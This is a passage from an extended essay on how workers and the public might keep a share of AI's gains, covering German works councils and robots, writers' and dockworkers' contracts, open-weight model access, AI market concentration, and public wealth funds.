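Economists have compared workers who face similar industrial robots but have different rights over them, a comparison still missing for AI. The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where the staff of any plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. They have to start the process themselves, and many never do. About 40 per cent of German workers have a council. Two car-parts factories can therefore install similar robots while their workers have very different powers over what happens next. If the control view is right, the robots should do less harm in the factory with the council.

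A council can veto a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule it. Managers also need its agreement on working hours, monitoring and performance pay, and they must consult it when they bring in new technology. It can't bargain over wages directly, but it can negotiate which pay grade a worker belongs in.

### German plants that bought robots

Findeisen and colleagues studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years, and paired each one with a worker at a plant that had never used robots. Paired workers had the same sex, contract type, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay, experience and employer size. Their plants either both had a council or both lacked one. The sample was about 17,700 workers in 718 plants.

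They then estimated how robots affected workers separately for plants with and without a council. About 12 per cent of all the workers left their plant within three years. In plants with a council, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay. Plants that install robots often grow, so they may need their existing staff for new tasks. In plants without a council, robots didn't make workers any more likely to stay, and the workers' chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 percentage point.

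Older workers faced the greatest risk. Without a council, robots made workers aged 55 and over about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job three years later. A council offset about 2 of those points. Younger workers who lost their jobs mostly found others.

Councils had no effect on the average worker's pay. But workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, had their pay cut in plants without a council and not in plants with one, a difference of about 3.5 per cent. Older workers show a similar pattern, though that estimate is imprecise. The pay figures cover only people who stayed at the plant, so they leave out any pay that others lost by moving.

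Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers. Before the robots were installed, the share in training was about 5 points higher than in plants without councils, a gap that could be chance. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time of installation, then fell back to about 7. Meanwhile, the lead of plants with councils in value added per worker grew from about 12 per cent, which could also be chance, to 30 per cent.

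Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes a firm give some weight to what displaced workers lose, so the firm turns down so-so automation and buys machines that save more. The mix of robots fits this explanation, since plants with councils had no more robots per worker, but a larger share of them were the big, productive kind that work behind a safety fence. However, if councils were blocking the least useful machines, fewer plants with councils should have adopted robots at all, and Findeisen and colleagues find no such difference. The extra training may explain more of the productivity gain. The comparisons of training, robots and productivity all use far fewer observations than the retention results, and Findeisen and colleagues treat them as descriptive.

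### When replacements are hard to find

Findeisen and colleagues found that councils raised retention only in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy in their area and occupations, where replacements were easy to find. Among the rest, plants without a council kept their workers just as well as those with one, presumably because replacing them would have been expensive.

This result supports the control view more than it first appears to. Among these plants, the council mattered most to the workers who were easiest to replace, whereas the technology view predicts that workers' rights will matter less as employers need those workers less. A legal right seems to have given these workers the bargaining power that workers elsewhere had because they were scarce.

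But these workers were easy to replace with other people. The plant still needed somebody to run the line, so keeping a worker cost it fairly little. When a machine can do all of someone's work, a council that protects that person is asking the employer to pay a full wage for nothing. The German data include few or no such cases.

Nobody assigned the councils to plants at random. Plants that have them tend to be larger and more productive, and to pay better. Findeisen and colleagues still find the effect when they allow for plant size and for investment in buildings and computers, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For example, a well-run plant might have loyal staff who elect a council, and might also retrain people when robots arrive. Good management, rather than the council, would then explain the retraining.

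### Six jobs per robot, or none

The United States and Germany differ much more than German plants differ from one another. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated how robots affected American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of robots in each area, so they predicted the number from the area's mix of industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. Each additional robot per thousand workers cut the share of local people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and local wages by 0.77 per cent. The national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42 per cent of wages, because other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods and a share of the profits.

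Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied almost the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two new jobs appeared in other sectors, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Robots had no measurable effect on total employment, even though Germany had many more of them per worker than the United States.

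Germany's stronger unions and works councils may be part of the answer, as a supporter of the control view would argue, but the countries also differ in other ways. Germany exports many cars, and Dauth and colleagues find that the new service jobs came mainly from robots in car-making. If robots helped German car firms sell more abroad, some of the jobs Germany gained may have come at the expense of car workers elsewhere.

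Comparing regions within Germany avoids some of this difficulty. Robots made workers more likely to stay with their employer, and this effect was twice as large in regions with above-average union membership as elsewhere. Manufacturing in the more unionised regions also lost about a third as many jobs for the same exposure to robots. However, the job-loss estimates are so imprecise that this difference could be due to chance, and Dauth and colleagues warn that the regions may also differ in ways unrelated to unions.

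About three-quarters of the increase in retention came from people who moved to a different occupation at the same plant, usually a better-paid one with less routine work. Earnings fell significantly for those who had to leave for another plant or industry. Average earnings hardly changed, so the average alone doesn't show what happened to either group.

### Jobs for those already inside

Works councils answer to the workers who elect them, and job applicants have no vote. In Findeisen and colleagues' study, when robots arrived, plants with councils hired significantly fewer new people than plants without them, while total employment changed by about the same amount in both. The councils therefore affected who had the jobs more than how many jobs there were. *Technologisation*, a public summary from ZEW, the German research institute where one of the researchers works, presents the councils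 more favorably, saying that robots often lead to job cuts and that works councils prevent them. This is true of existing workers but not of the plant's total headcount.

Even without councils, young people bore most of the adjustment in Germany. Dauth and colleagues find that manufacturing shrank largely because firms hired fewer people who were just starting work. Most of these young people seem to have gone into services instead, and those in districts with more robots were more likely to go to university. They may therefore have ended up no worse off. The American payroll records also show firms tending to cut hiring rather than fire workers, although it isn't clear that young Americans have comparable alternatives.

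Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), in *Robots and Unions*, studied 28 countries between 1998 and 2019 and found that unions make the effects of robots worse for outsiders, at least in industry. As robots spread in countries with strong unions, fewer young people and fewer people with little education worked in industry, while graduates gained. Where robots were spreading fastest, the predicted share of workers under 35 with industrial jobs was almost twice as high in countries with weak unions as in countries with strong ones.

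The results for unemployment are more favourable to unions. As robots spread, the unemployment rate of people with little education stayed roughly constant in countries with strong unions. It fell in countries with weak unions, but it started higher there and at its lowest only matched the rate in the strongly unionised countries. People who couldn't get factory jobs had apparently found other work, continued studying or stopped looking for work.

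In the German regions, by contrast, manufacturing jobs for young people entering work fell less where unions were strong, although this estimate is again imprecise. Müller, an economist at the Halle Institute for Economic Research, and co-authors also find that the new work robots create in German plants benefits the young most. The comparison between countries is probably the weaker evidence, because Haapanala and colleagues have only one figure for union membership in each country, and countries with strong unions also differ in their schools, benefits and industries. But the drop in hiring at plants with councils is hard to dismiss, since we would expect a plant to hire less if it keeps more of its old staff and doesn't grow any faster.

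A council could reduce this problem by bargaining for a minimum number of apprentices as well as for its own members' jobs. But its members may prefer to keep the places for themselves.

### Whether a say slows automation

On the competition view, a firm that gives its workers a veto should fall behind rivals that don't. Economists call a version of this argument *hold-up*. Once a firm has paid for a machine, workers can threaten not to operate it unless they get a raise, so a firm that expects this buys fewer machines. But strong unions might also lead firms to buy more machines, because expensive workers are worth replacing and workers can't make this threat over a robot that runs by itself.

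Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, examined more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. They were also more likely to use AI tools for analysing data, which is one of the few results that bear directly on AI. The link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the representatives' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work, so perhaps representatives help firms get more out of the machines. Strikes and difficulty in firing people didn't seem to explain the link. Belloc and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

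The pattern is similar across countries. In the LSE Business Review, Van Overbeke discusses a study of 25 rich countries and reports that industry uses more robots where employers and workers bargain through works councils and similar bodies. Robots did not clearly reduce working hours or labour's share of income in those countries, whereas in the United States they seem to have cut labour's share. Van Overbeke's explanation is that workers who trust a promise of no redundancies will share what they know about the job and retrain. The promise is easier to trust when a council can enforce it.

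These findings count against the claim that competition rules out giving workers a say. But they don't show that workers would keep that say under fiercer competition, because a promise of no redundancies costs a firm little while robots make it grow, and would cost much more if the firm could do the same work with a tenth of the staff.

Workers' rights may also affect which jobs a machine can take. Using surveys of European workers from 2010 and 2015, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021) found in *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* that people with representatives had jobs that were harder to automate, especially if they had little education. Their explanation is that job design and worker organisation affect each other. Employers who want to control unorganised workers give them simple, repetitive tasks that are easy to supervise, and such tasks are also easy to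 automate. People with more interesting jobs have more reason to organise, and a firm whose workers have organised has more to gain from giving them varied work.

If this is right, technology alone doesn't determine how replaceable a worker is, which supports the control view in a way that the comparisons of robots don't. However, the study used estimates of what machines could do in the 2010s, when complex and varied work was fairly safe. Language models can now do a lot of that work well, so having such a job may protect people less than it used to.

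### Writers and dockworkers

Few unions have bargained over AI for long enough to show results. The best-known case is the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers and struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require them to. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. AI can't count as a writer, and AI-generated text can't count as source material, so a studio can't generate a script, hire someone to fix it and then give that person less credit or pay on the grounds that they only adapted existing work.

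These terms protect the pay and credit of whoever gets the job, but they don't require studios to hire a minimum number of writers. A writer with a good AI assistant might do the work that used to take two. Other parts of the contract do set minimums. For certain series, studios must employ at least two writers in addition to the showrunner during production, and the 2026 contract extends that rule to more series.

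According to the WGA's summary, the 2026 contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. A studio that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a discussion, which may include payment for the writers. The contract doesn't give the union a right to refuse the licence or a guaranteed share of the money.

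The writers' bargaining position had probably weakened. The union says the industry had shrunk, leaving fewer jobs, and it made its health fund a priority in the talks. The studios agreed to put another $280 million into the fund, and most minimum rates rose by only 1.5 per cent in the first year. WGA (2026) announced in April that 90 per cent of those voting had approved the deal. Screen Daily reports that only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The contract lasts until May 2030, a year longer than usual. If AI becomes able to write a good script by itself before then, the writers will have to rely on terms agreed before it had that ability.

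Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have stronger terms. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, raises pay by 62 per cent, rules out fully automated terminals, and ties the use of partly automated equipment to agreements on staffing.

The dockworkers could get more because a strike at the ports quickly stops a large part of the country's trade, whereas a studio can keep working from finished scripts for months. The ban on full automation also keeps strikes effective, since a strike would do little harm to a port that could run without dockworkers. One contract covers ports along both coasts, so no port under it can undercut another by automating first. The contract is therefore the kind of common rule proposed under the competition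 view. Ports outside the contract can still automate and compete for the same cargo, and the dockworkers' high pay gives their employers more reason to automate as soon as the contract allows.

### Bargaining over what AI learns from

Besides labour, writers, journalists and researchers supply AI companies with the text and data that models learn from. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that these groups bargain together over that material.

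Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero however much it cost to produce. Vincent and colleagues want to solve this problem. Suppose an AI company wants the archives of local newspapers, and any 900 out of 1,000 would do. No single paper can hold out for a good price, because the company can buy from another. If all 1,000 negotiate together, the company has no other seller to turn to. Without an arrangement like this, Vincent and colleagues expect the value of information to go to the few companies that can gather and process it on a huge scale, while everyone else loses the incentive to produce any.

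Under the proposal, people who produce information would hand their rights to an intermediary they trust, much as workers join a union. The intermediary would negotiate payment, limits on how the AI company may use the data, and reports on how the company has used it. Ordinary users could do the same with records of their chatbot conversations.

Competition law is an obstacle because rival sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators in the United States, Canada and Europe to state that such groups are lawful, or to write new exemptions for them. Members would also have to stop AI companies from simply taking the material from the open web. Both sides would need better ways to measure how much a given set of data improves a model, or they would have little basis for agreeing on a price.

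This remains a proposal, and the writers' new right to notice and a discussion is a very modest version of it. The studios also own most of the scripts, so they do the licensing and the writers can only ask for a share. Many journalists and programmers are in the same position. A stronger market for information would help their employers first, and how much reached the workers would depend on their bargaining power at work, which AI threatens.

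The proposal has an advantage over a strike because it needs no workplace. A journalist who has lost her job can still withhold an archive she owns, or join a group that does. But she can't take back what a model has already learned, and her leverage lasts only as long as AI companies want new human writing. The proposal would also do little for cleaners or drivers, unless they controlled valuable records of their work.

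### A strike that saves the employer money

Every form of worker say depends in some way on the employer needing people. Suppose a firm sells $1,000 of goods a day and pays $300 in wages. A strike that stops all production costs the firm $700 a day, because it loses the sales but saves the wages. If AI can keep 90 per cent of production going without the staff, a strike costs the firm $100 a day in sales and saves it $300 in wages, so the firm is $200 a day better off while the strike lasts.

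A veto over dismissals holds up better, because it rests on law. The firm in this example would like to dismiss everyone, and a council could stop it. But the firm could offer people money to leave, wait for the others to retire, and put its next investment into a site with hardly any staff. (Whether governments would keep such laws if they no longer depended on people's work is a further question.)

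People who have already lost their jobs are in an even weaker position. An essay in The New Republic argues that the old labour movements grew out of a shared craft, workplace and opponent, and that AI scatters people before they can see themselves as a group. Many of those at risk never thought of themselves as labour. The essay says the first certified union at a major American technology company came in 2022, at the games maker Activision Blizzard. It adds that professions that stop hiring beginners will shrink, and so will any organisation that represents them.

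The essay probably exaggerates how far this has gone. American payroll records show that experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have mostly kept them, so they can still organise with colleagues and withhold their work. The Hollywood writers and the dockworkers both won their terms while employers couldn't manage without them. Other workers who want a say over AI would do well to ask for it soon, and to seek legal rights, which wouldn't expire with a contract as the dockworkers' terms do in 2030.

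None of this would do much to help beginners who were never hired. Even under the German law, a plant that needed only four permanent employees would have too few to qualify for a works council, however many robots it had.

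## Giving everyone access to the tools

If good models are free or cheap, a beginner whom no firm will hire could use them to start her own business and offer work that used to take an office full of people. Supporters of wider access hope that enough people will do this to stop a few companies from deciding who uses AI and on what terms.

Open-weight models are the main way to give everyone access to AI. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them, adapt them, and keep them if the developer closes down or raises its prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who can use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. Companies that rent out AI over the internet have little reason to offer either tool.

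Governments can also build their own models. According to Schneier and Sanders, Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on existing public computers, using only data licensed for AI. They published the data and training code as well as the weights, which is rare. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People can run and adapt those models but can't fully check what went into them.

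A free model still needs a chip to run on, so access also depends on cheap compute. Small models have improved quickly enough to help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best AI of a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

### Avert, diffuse, democratise

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that states and companies that no longer need ordinary people's work will stop caring about them. Their ambitious programme for spreading AI is to "avert, diffuse and democratise".

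To avert catastrophe, they want governments to fund protection against AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and rewriting insecure old software. This is partly because they expect that after a disaster, governments would give a small group control of AI for safety's sake, and they doubt that group would ever give it up. To strengthen democracy, they want stronger laws on corruption and campaign finance, faster courts and legislatures, and AI systems that give politicians a detailed picture of what voters want.

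Diffusion is the part that concerns access. In the short run, Drago and Laine want tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and models that small businesses can easily train on their own knowledge. Later, when few people can compete with AI, they want everyone to have an AI agent that acts on their judgement and earns them an income. They compare this to the personal computer. Without it, they argue, computers would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies gather power. Once ordinary people had computers, start-ups could challenge established firms.

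But a personal computer needed a person to use it, so like Trammell and Patel's hammers, it made workers more valuable. An AI agent that can do a whole job doesn't need a worker. Drago and Laine accept that helping people compete with AI is not a permanent solution, and they mainly hope to prolong the period in which people are useful. In April 2025 they thought this period would last at least a few years, partly because AI seemed almost seven years away from reliably doing a task that takes a person a month. AI has since improved faster than the trend they relied on, so the period may be shorter than they thought.

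Drago and Laine also worry about price. If an AI system that can mostly do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can afford it but most individuals can't. Open models help by forcing prices down, but lower prices also increase what a company saves by replacing a worker. If the company pays someone $60,000 to do the job, it saves $40,000 by replacing them at $20,000. If competition cuts the price to $2,000, the worker can buy the system too, but the company saves $58,000.

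### A translator with a free model

Consider a translator who does 2,000 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $200. An open model then drafts the text for her to correct, which doubles her output to 4,000 words. (Leave aside for now the cost of running the model.)

If she is the only translator with the model, the extra words are too few to affect the market price, and she earns $400 a day.

If all 1,000 translators in the market get the model, they can produce 4 million words a day instead of 2 million, but they have to cut their prices to sell them all. If clients still spend $200,000 a day in total, the price falls to 5 cents a word and she earns $200 a day again. Clients get twice as many words for the same money. She can't give up the model either, because without it she would earn only $100 a day at the new price.

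How many translators can make a living depends on how much more translation people want, just as Hinton's doctors depended on patients wanting more care. If clients would buy only 3 million words a day at 5 cents each, there is full-time work for 750 translators, and the rest must leave or work for less. If clients would buy 8 million, there is work for 2,000, and the existing translators earn more than $200 a day until newcomers arrive.

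Finally, the clients start using the model themselves. If an employee who reads both languages can check a draft at a cost of 2 cents a word, no client will pay the translator more than that for ordinary text. Even with a full day of work, she then earns at most $80.

| Who has the model | Price per word | Her words per day | Her daily income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 cents | 2,000 | $200 |
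| She alone | 10 cents | 4,000 | $400 |
| Every translator | 5 cents | 4,000 | $200 |
| Every translator and every client | 2 cents at most | 4,000 | $80 at most |

Clients now save 8 cents on every word. If one company controlled the only good model, it could charge nearly 8 cents a word for its use, and clients would still prefer using the model to hiring an unaided translator at the old price. A free model removes that power and leaves the savings with the clients, but none of the money goes back to the translator.

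Clients may not keep it all, because free software makes whatever is still scarce more valuable. If chips are scarce, their owners could charge clients most of the 8 cents, much as Growiec and colleagues' model predicts. Translators can also have something scarce. If the law requires a sworn translator for contracts and few people hold the licence, those few could double their output, keep charging 10 cents and earn $400 a day. A translator whom readers trust with poetry might do equally well.

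The translator is also a customer, and cheap AI in other trades lowers the prices she pays. But to make up for a fall from $200 to $80, the prices of everything she buys would have to drop by 60 per cent. Software or legal advice might become that much cheaper, but her rent is much less likely to.

### Will a few companies control the supply?

Clients keep the savings only if they can choose between suppliers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, and answering one more question costs very little. If ten firms each spend $1 billion training similar models, they spend $10 billion on something one of them could have supplied for $1 billion.

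Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They add that competition has cut prices. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for its best public model. By August, it charged $1.25 for a better one.

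Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that catching up is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics point out that this figure excludes the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

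They give two reasons to expect this to continue. Better methods halve the compute needed to match a given model about every eight months. Each further improvement at the frontier takes far more compute than the last, so a developer with much less compute ends up only slightly behind. They doubt that having more users will give the leaders a lasting advantage, because companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems rather than by training them on more human text.

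However, the leaders' spending keeps rising. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. If the best model costs $1 billion to train today, the best model of eight months ago cost $500 million, and matching that older model now would cost $250 million. In another eight months, the leader will spend $2 billion and a follower the same distance behind will spend $500 million. The follower always pays a quarter of what the leader pays, but its bill also doubles every eight months. Large companies and governments may be able to afford that for years, but a university or a cooperative soon could not.

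Free models therefore depend on the fairly few organisations that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. Schneier and Sanders suggest that China encourages these giveaways to spread its technology and perhaps its influence. If those motives changed, people could keep the models they already had but might get no new ones.

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, although AMD, Intel and Google are challenging Nvidia, the leading chip designer. By their figures, OpenAI may spend around $5 billion answering users' questions, several times the cost of training a model. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce the cost of answering questions. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Nvidia and Amazon, which sell chips and cloud computing.

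Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where annual output has grown from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of that, or $100 billion each, so almost all the benefit of AI goes to others. They acknowledge that a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain could take that benefit before it reaches ordinary people. The scenario also leaves out wages, which are the translator's problem. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about AI companies, she could be left with no clients in a market with plenty of AI suppliers.

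### How far behind free models are

In late 2026 open models are months behind the best closed models, though the size of the gap depends on the test. If they were years behind, free access would mean access to something much worse. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models took to match scores the best closed models had already reached. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at skills useful for attacking and defending computers. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests whose questions are public from tests whose questions are secret.

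| Measure | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Length of task a model can do, September 2026 (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Earlier scores of closed models, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
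| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests suggest that the usual figure of about four months understates how far open models lag behind closed ones, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. All these figures also compare open models only with closed models that the public can use, so they leave out any better models that companies keep for themselves.

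Open models are usually cheaper. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best one scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. Open models are also good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that DeepSeek's R1 impressed people in January 2025 but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

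Using a six-month-old model puts a translator at little disadvantage, but it might badly hurt someone who competes directly against users of the best model, such as a trader or a lawyer in a large case.

### Adapting a model without publishing it

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes a way to widen access without publishing the weights. A law or strong industry norm would require AI companies to let outsiders *fine-tune* their best models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. Companies might have to give their weights to secure third parties that would run this service. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve their users faithfully.

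Greenblatt mainly hopes that everyone could have an AI representative that looks after their interests. It might notice, for example, that a company no longer answered to its shareholders, and warn them while they still had the power to act. Greenblatt thinks that open models will struggle to compete with those of the big companies, and that forcing companies to publish very capable models would be dangerous. Letting people fine-tune the companies' models through a service would be safer, because the service could still block work on biological weapons. It would also let AI companies make roughly as much money as before, so they might resist it less.

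One commenter objected that AI companies have power because they make profits and keep better models for themselves, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that firms selling fine-tuned versions might take some of the profit. Greenblatt partly answers the point about better models by asking companies to release new ones more often. A harder objection is that a representative needs something to bargain with. If robots can do everything a labourer can, even excellent advice may not give the labourer much leverage.

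Greenblatt also doubts Drago and Laine's plan, in *The Intelligence Curse*, to build tools that keep people competitive, because businesses already have huge incentives to build such tools and more of them might speed up AI. One of the two welcomed the fine-tuning idea but disagreed on this point, arguing that the race to build independent AI agents owes about as much to the industry's culture as to the technology, in which case determined people could still steer it. If Greenblatt is right, funding more of these tools would gain people little time.

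Fine-tuning would not change the translator's position much. She could train the best model on her own glossaries and past work, which might give her an advantage for a while, but other translators and large clients could do the same with theirs.

### What wide release costs in security

Anyone, including criminals, can download an open model and remove the safeguards its developer built in. The developer can't take the model back or watch how people use it. Closed models offer more protection, but it is incomplete because people illegally resell access to them.

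Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November, is about attackers who use hacking software that runs AI agents. The agents work quickly, search thoroughly and can run without breaks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine such software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

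The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are fairly easy to detect, at least for now. Defenders can use AI too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

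Open models' lag in cyber skills also gives defenders some time. If the best closed models are six months ahead, software companies can use them to find flaws before open models can. But a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model, GLM 5.3, turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. An NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI to defend a system unsupervised.

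This evidence supports Drago and Laine's wish to strengthen defences as AI spreads. It doesn't make a good case for banning all open models, since attackers have other sources and a national ban would not remove copies that people already have. According to Mozilla, the United States debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. But for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, Greenblatt's approach looks safer than publishing the weights, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to disease.

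### What access does about the four harms

Access only partly offsets *lost income*. It lowers prices, stops AI suppliers from charging whatever they like, and helps people who own something scarce or who could never afford a translator. It doesn't replace the wages of someone whose work has become cheap. It may even push wages down, because in Restrepo's model cheaper compute lowers the ceiling on pay.

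Giving everyone access does less to restore *lost bargaining power*. A small firm with a free model can refuse an AI company's terms. A worker with the same model can threaten to leave her employer and work for herself, but the threat works only while customers still need her, and her employer has the model too.

The effect on *lost standing* varies. Māori broadcasters gain a tool that they control and that serves their community, while the translator's clients can now do without a skill she spent years learning. *Hardship during the change* could get worse, because a free model can reach every client within weeks and leave her little time to find other work. Free AI tutoring might help her retrain, if employers still need people for some other job she could do.

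In the translator's case, the technology stayed the same while access to it spread from one person to everyone, and her income fell from $400 to $80. This counts against the version of the control view that treats access as the remedy. A defender of the control view could fairly reply that she never owned anything that stayed scarce. If she had owned enough of the chips, or of her clients' businesses, some of the 8 cents saved on each word would have come back to her.

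## Spreading ownership of AI's profits

The translator could not easily buy enough shares to live on. If shares pay out 4 per cent a year, replacing an income of $200 a day over 250 working days would take $1.25 million in shares. Plans to spread ownership therefore usually rely on a government to give people shares or the income from them. Growiec and colleagues compare the main plans, and the village with ten owners shows how they differ.

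AI cut wages in that village to $1.50 a day and left $1,350 a day in profit. If the villagers shared about 41 per cent of the profit equally, each would get $5.50, and an ordinary villager would be back on $7. The village could try to arrange this in several ways:

- *Universal basic capital.* The village takes 41 per cent of the shares from the ten owners, once, and gives everyone an equal number. Each person then receives dividends as an owner.
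- *A public wealth fund.* One fund holds those shares for everybody. Its managers cast the votes, and the village council decides whether to pay out the income or spend it on a school.
- *A basic income paid from a capital tax.* The ten owners keep their shares and pay 41 per cent of their profits in tax every year, which the village hands out equally. A tax on robots or chips works in much the same way.
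- *Permits for compute and robots.* The village caps the number of chips and robots, auctions permits to build them, and divides the proceeds.
- *A token tax.* The village taxes the use of AI models, which handle text in tokens.

If profits double, the shares pay $11 a day without any new law. A basic income fixed at $5.50 wouldn't rise unless the village tied it to profits, and Growiec and colleagues expect the owners to lobby against that. The owners would also have a reason to hide profits or move them abroad, because the tax comes due every year. Permits are harder to dodge, since a company pays before it builds anything.

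A token tax works worst. If the owners of the AI software at first receive $350 of the profit, a 50 per cent tax on that gives each villager $1.75 a day. If software then becomes so plentiful that its owners earn only $50, the same tax gives each villager 25 cents. Growiec and colleagues expect something like this because, in their model, income ends up with the owners of hardware. The tax might do more good in the early years, when a few companies own most of the valuable software.

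This is why they favour plans tied to income from capital. Once machines do every essential task, their measure of inequality comes down to

variance of incomes = (1 − *t*)² × variance of capital incomes,

where *t* is the share of capital income that people divide equally and average income is set to 1. The tax on software has dropped out. Dividing half of all capital income equally cuts the variance by three-quarters and halves the Gini coefficient. Starting from 0.75, the figure for American wealth, it would fall to about 0.38, slightly below today's 0.42 for income before redistribution.

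Capital taxes and universal basic capital can produce the same incomes, but only universal basic capital changes who owns the machines. It works only if people can't sell their stakes. Otherwise villagers who needed cash would sell to the ten owners, who would gradually regain control of the machines.

Governments could tax land and energy, and nobody can move land abroad to avoid the tax. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of income worldwide, according to Trammell and Patel. In the village, that share would be $75 a day, so even a tax that took all of it would give each person only 75 cents a day. A tax on consumption could raise more, but it would start to fail if most output went into building more machines, because nobody consumes those.

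### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious plan for a public wealth fund is a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would issue new shares to the fund until it held half of all shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part first.

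Including hardware companies makes sense if Growiec and colleagues are right about where the income will go, because a fund with shares only in software developers might own the part of the industry whose share of income shrinks.

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 per cent of the fund's value, less running costs. Before those costs, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. A more cautious 4 per cent would be $280 billion, or about $820 each. Congress would have to approve the payout every year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of sending it to people.

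Either sum would be welcome, but neither comes close to replacing a wage. Paying everyone $40,000 a year at 4 per cent would take $1 million of capital per person, or $340 trillion altogether, which is almost 49 times the fund's estimated value.

Growth could close the gap, but how long that takes depends heavily on the growth rate. The table assumes a constant population and a fund that pays out 4 per cent of its value each year. The growth rates are after payouts and inflation.

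| Yearly growth of the fund | Years until it pays $10,000 each | Years until it pays $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 37 | 57 |
| 20 per cent | 14 | 21 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | 10 |

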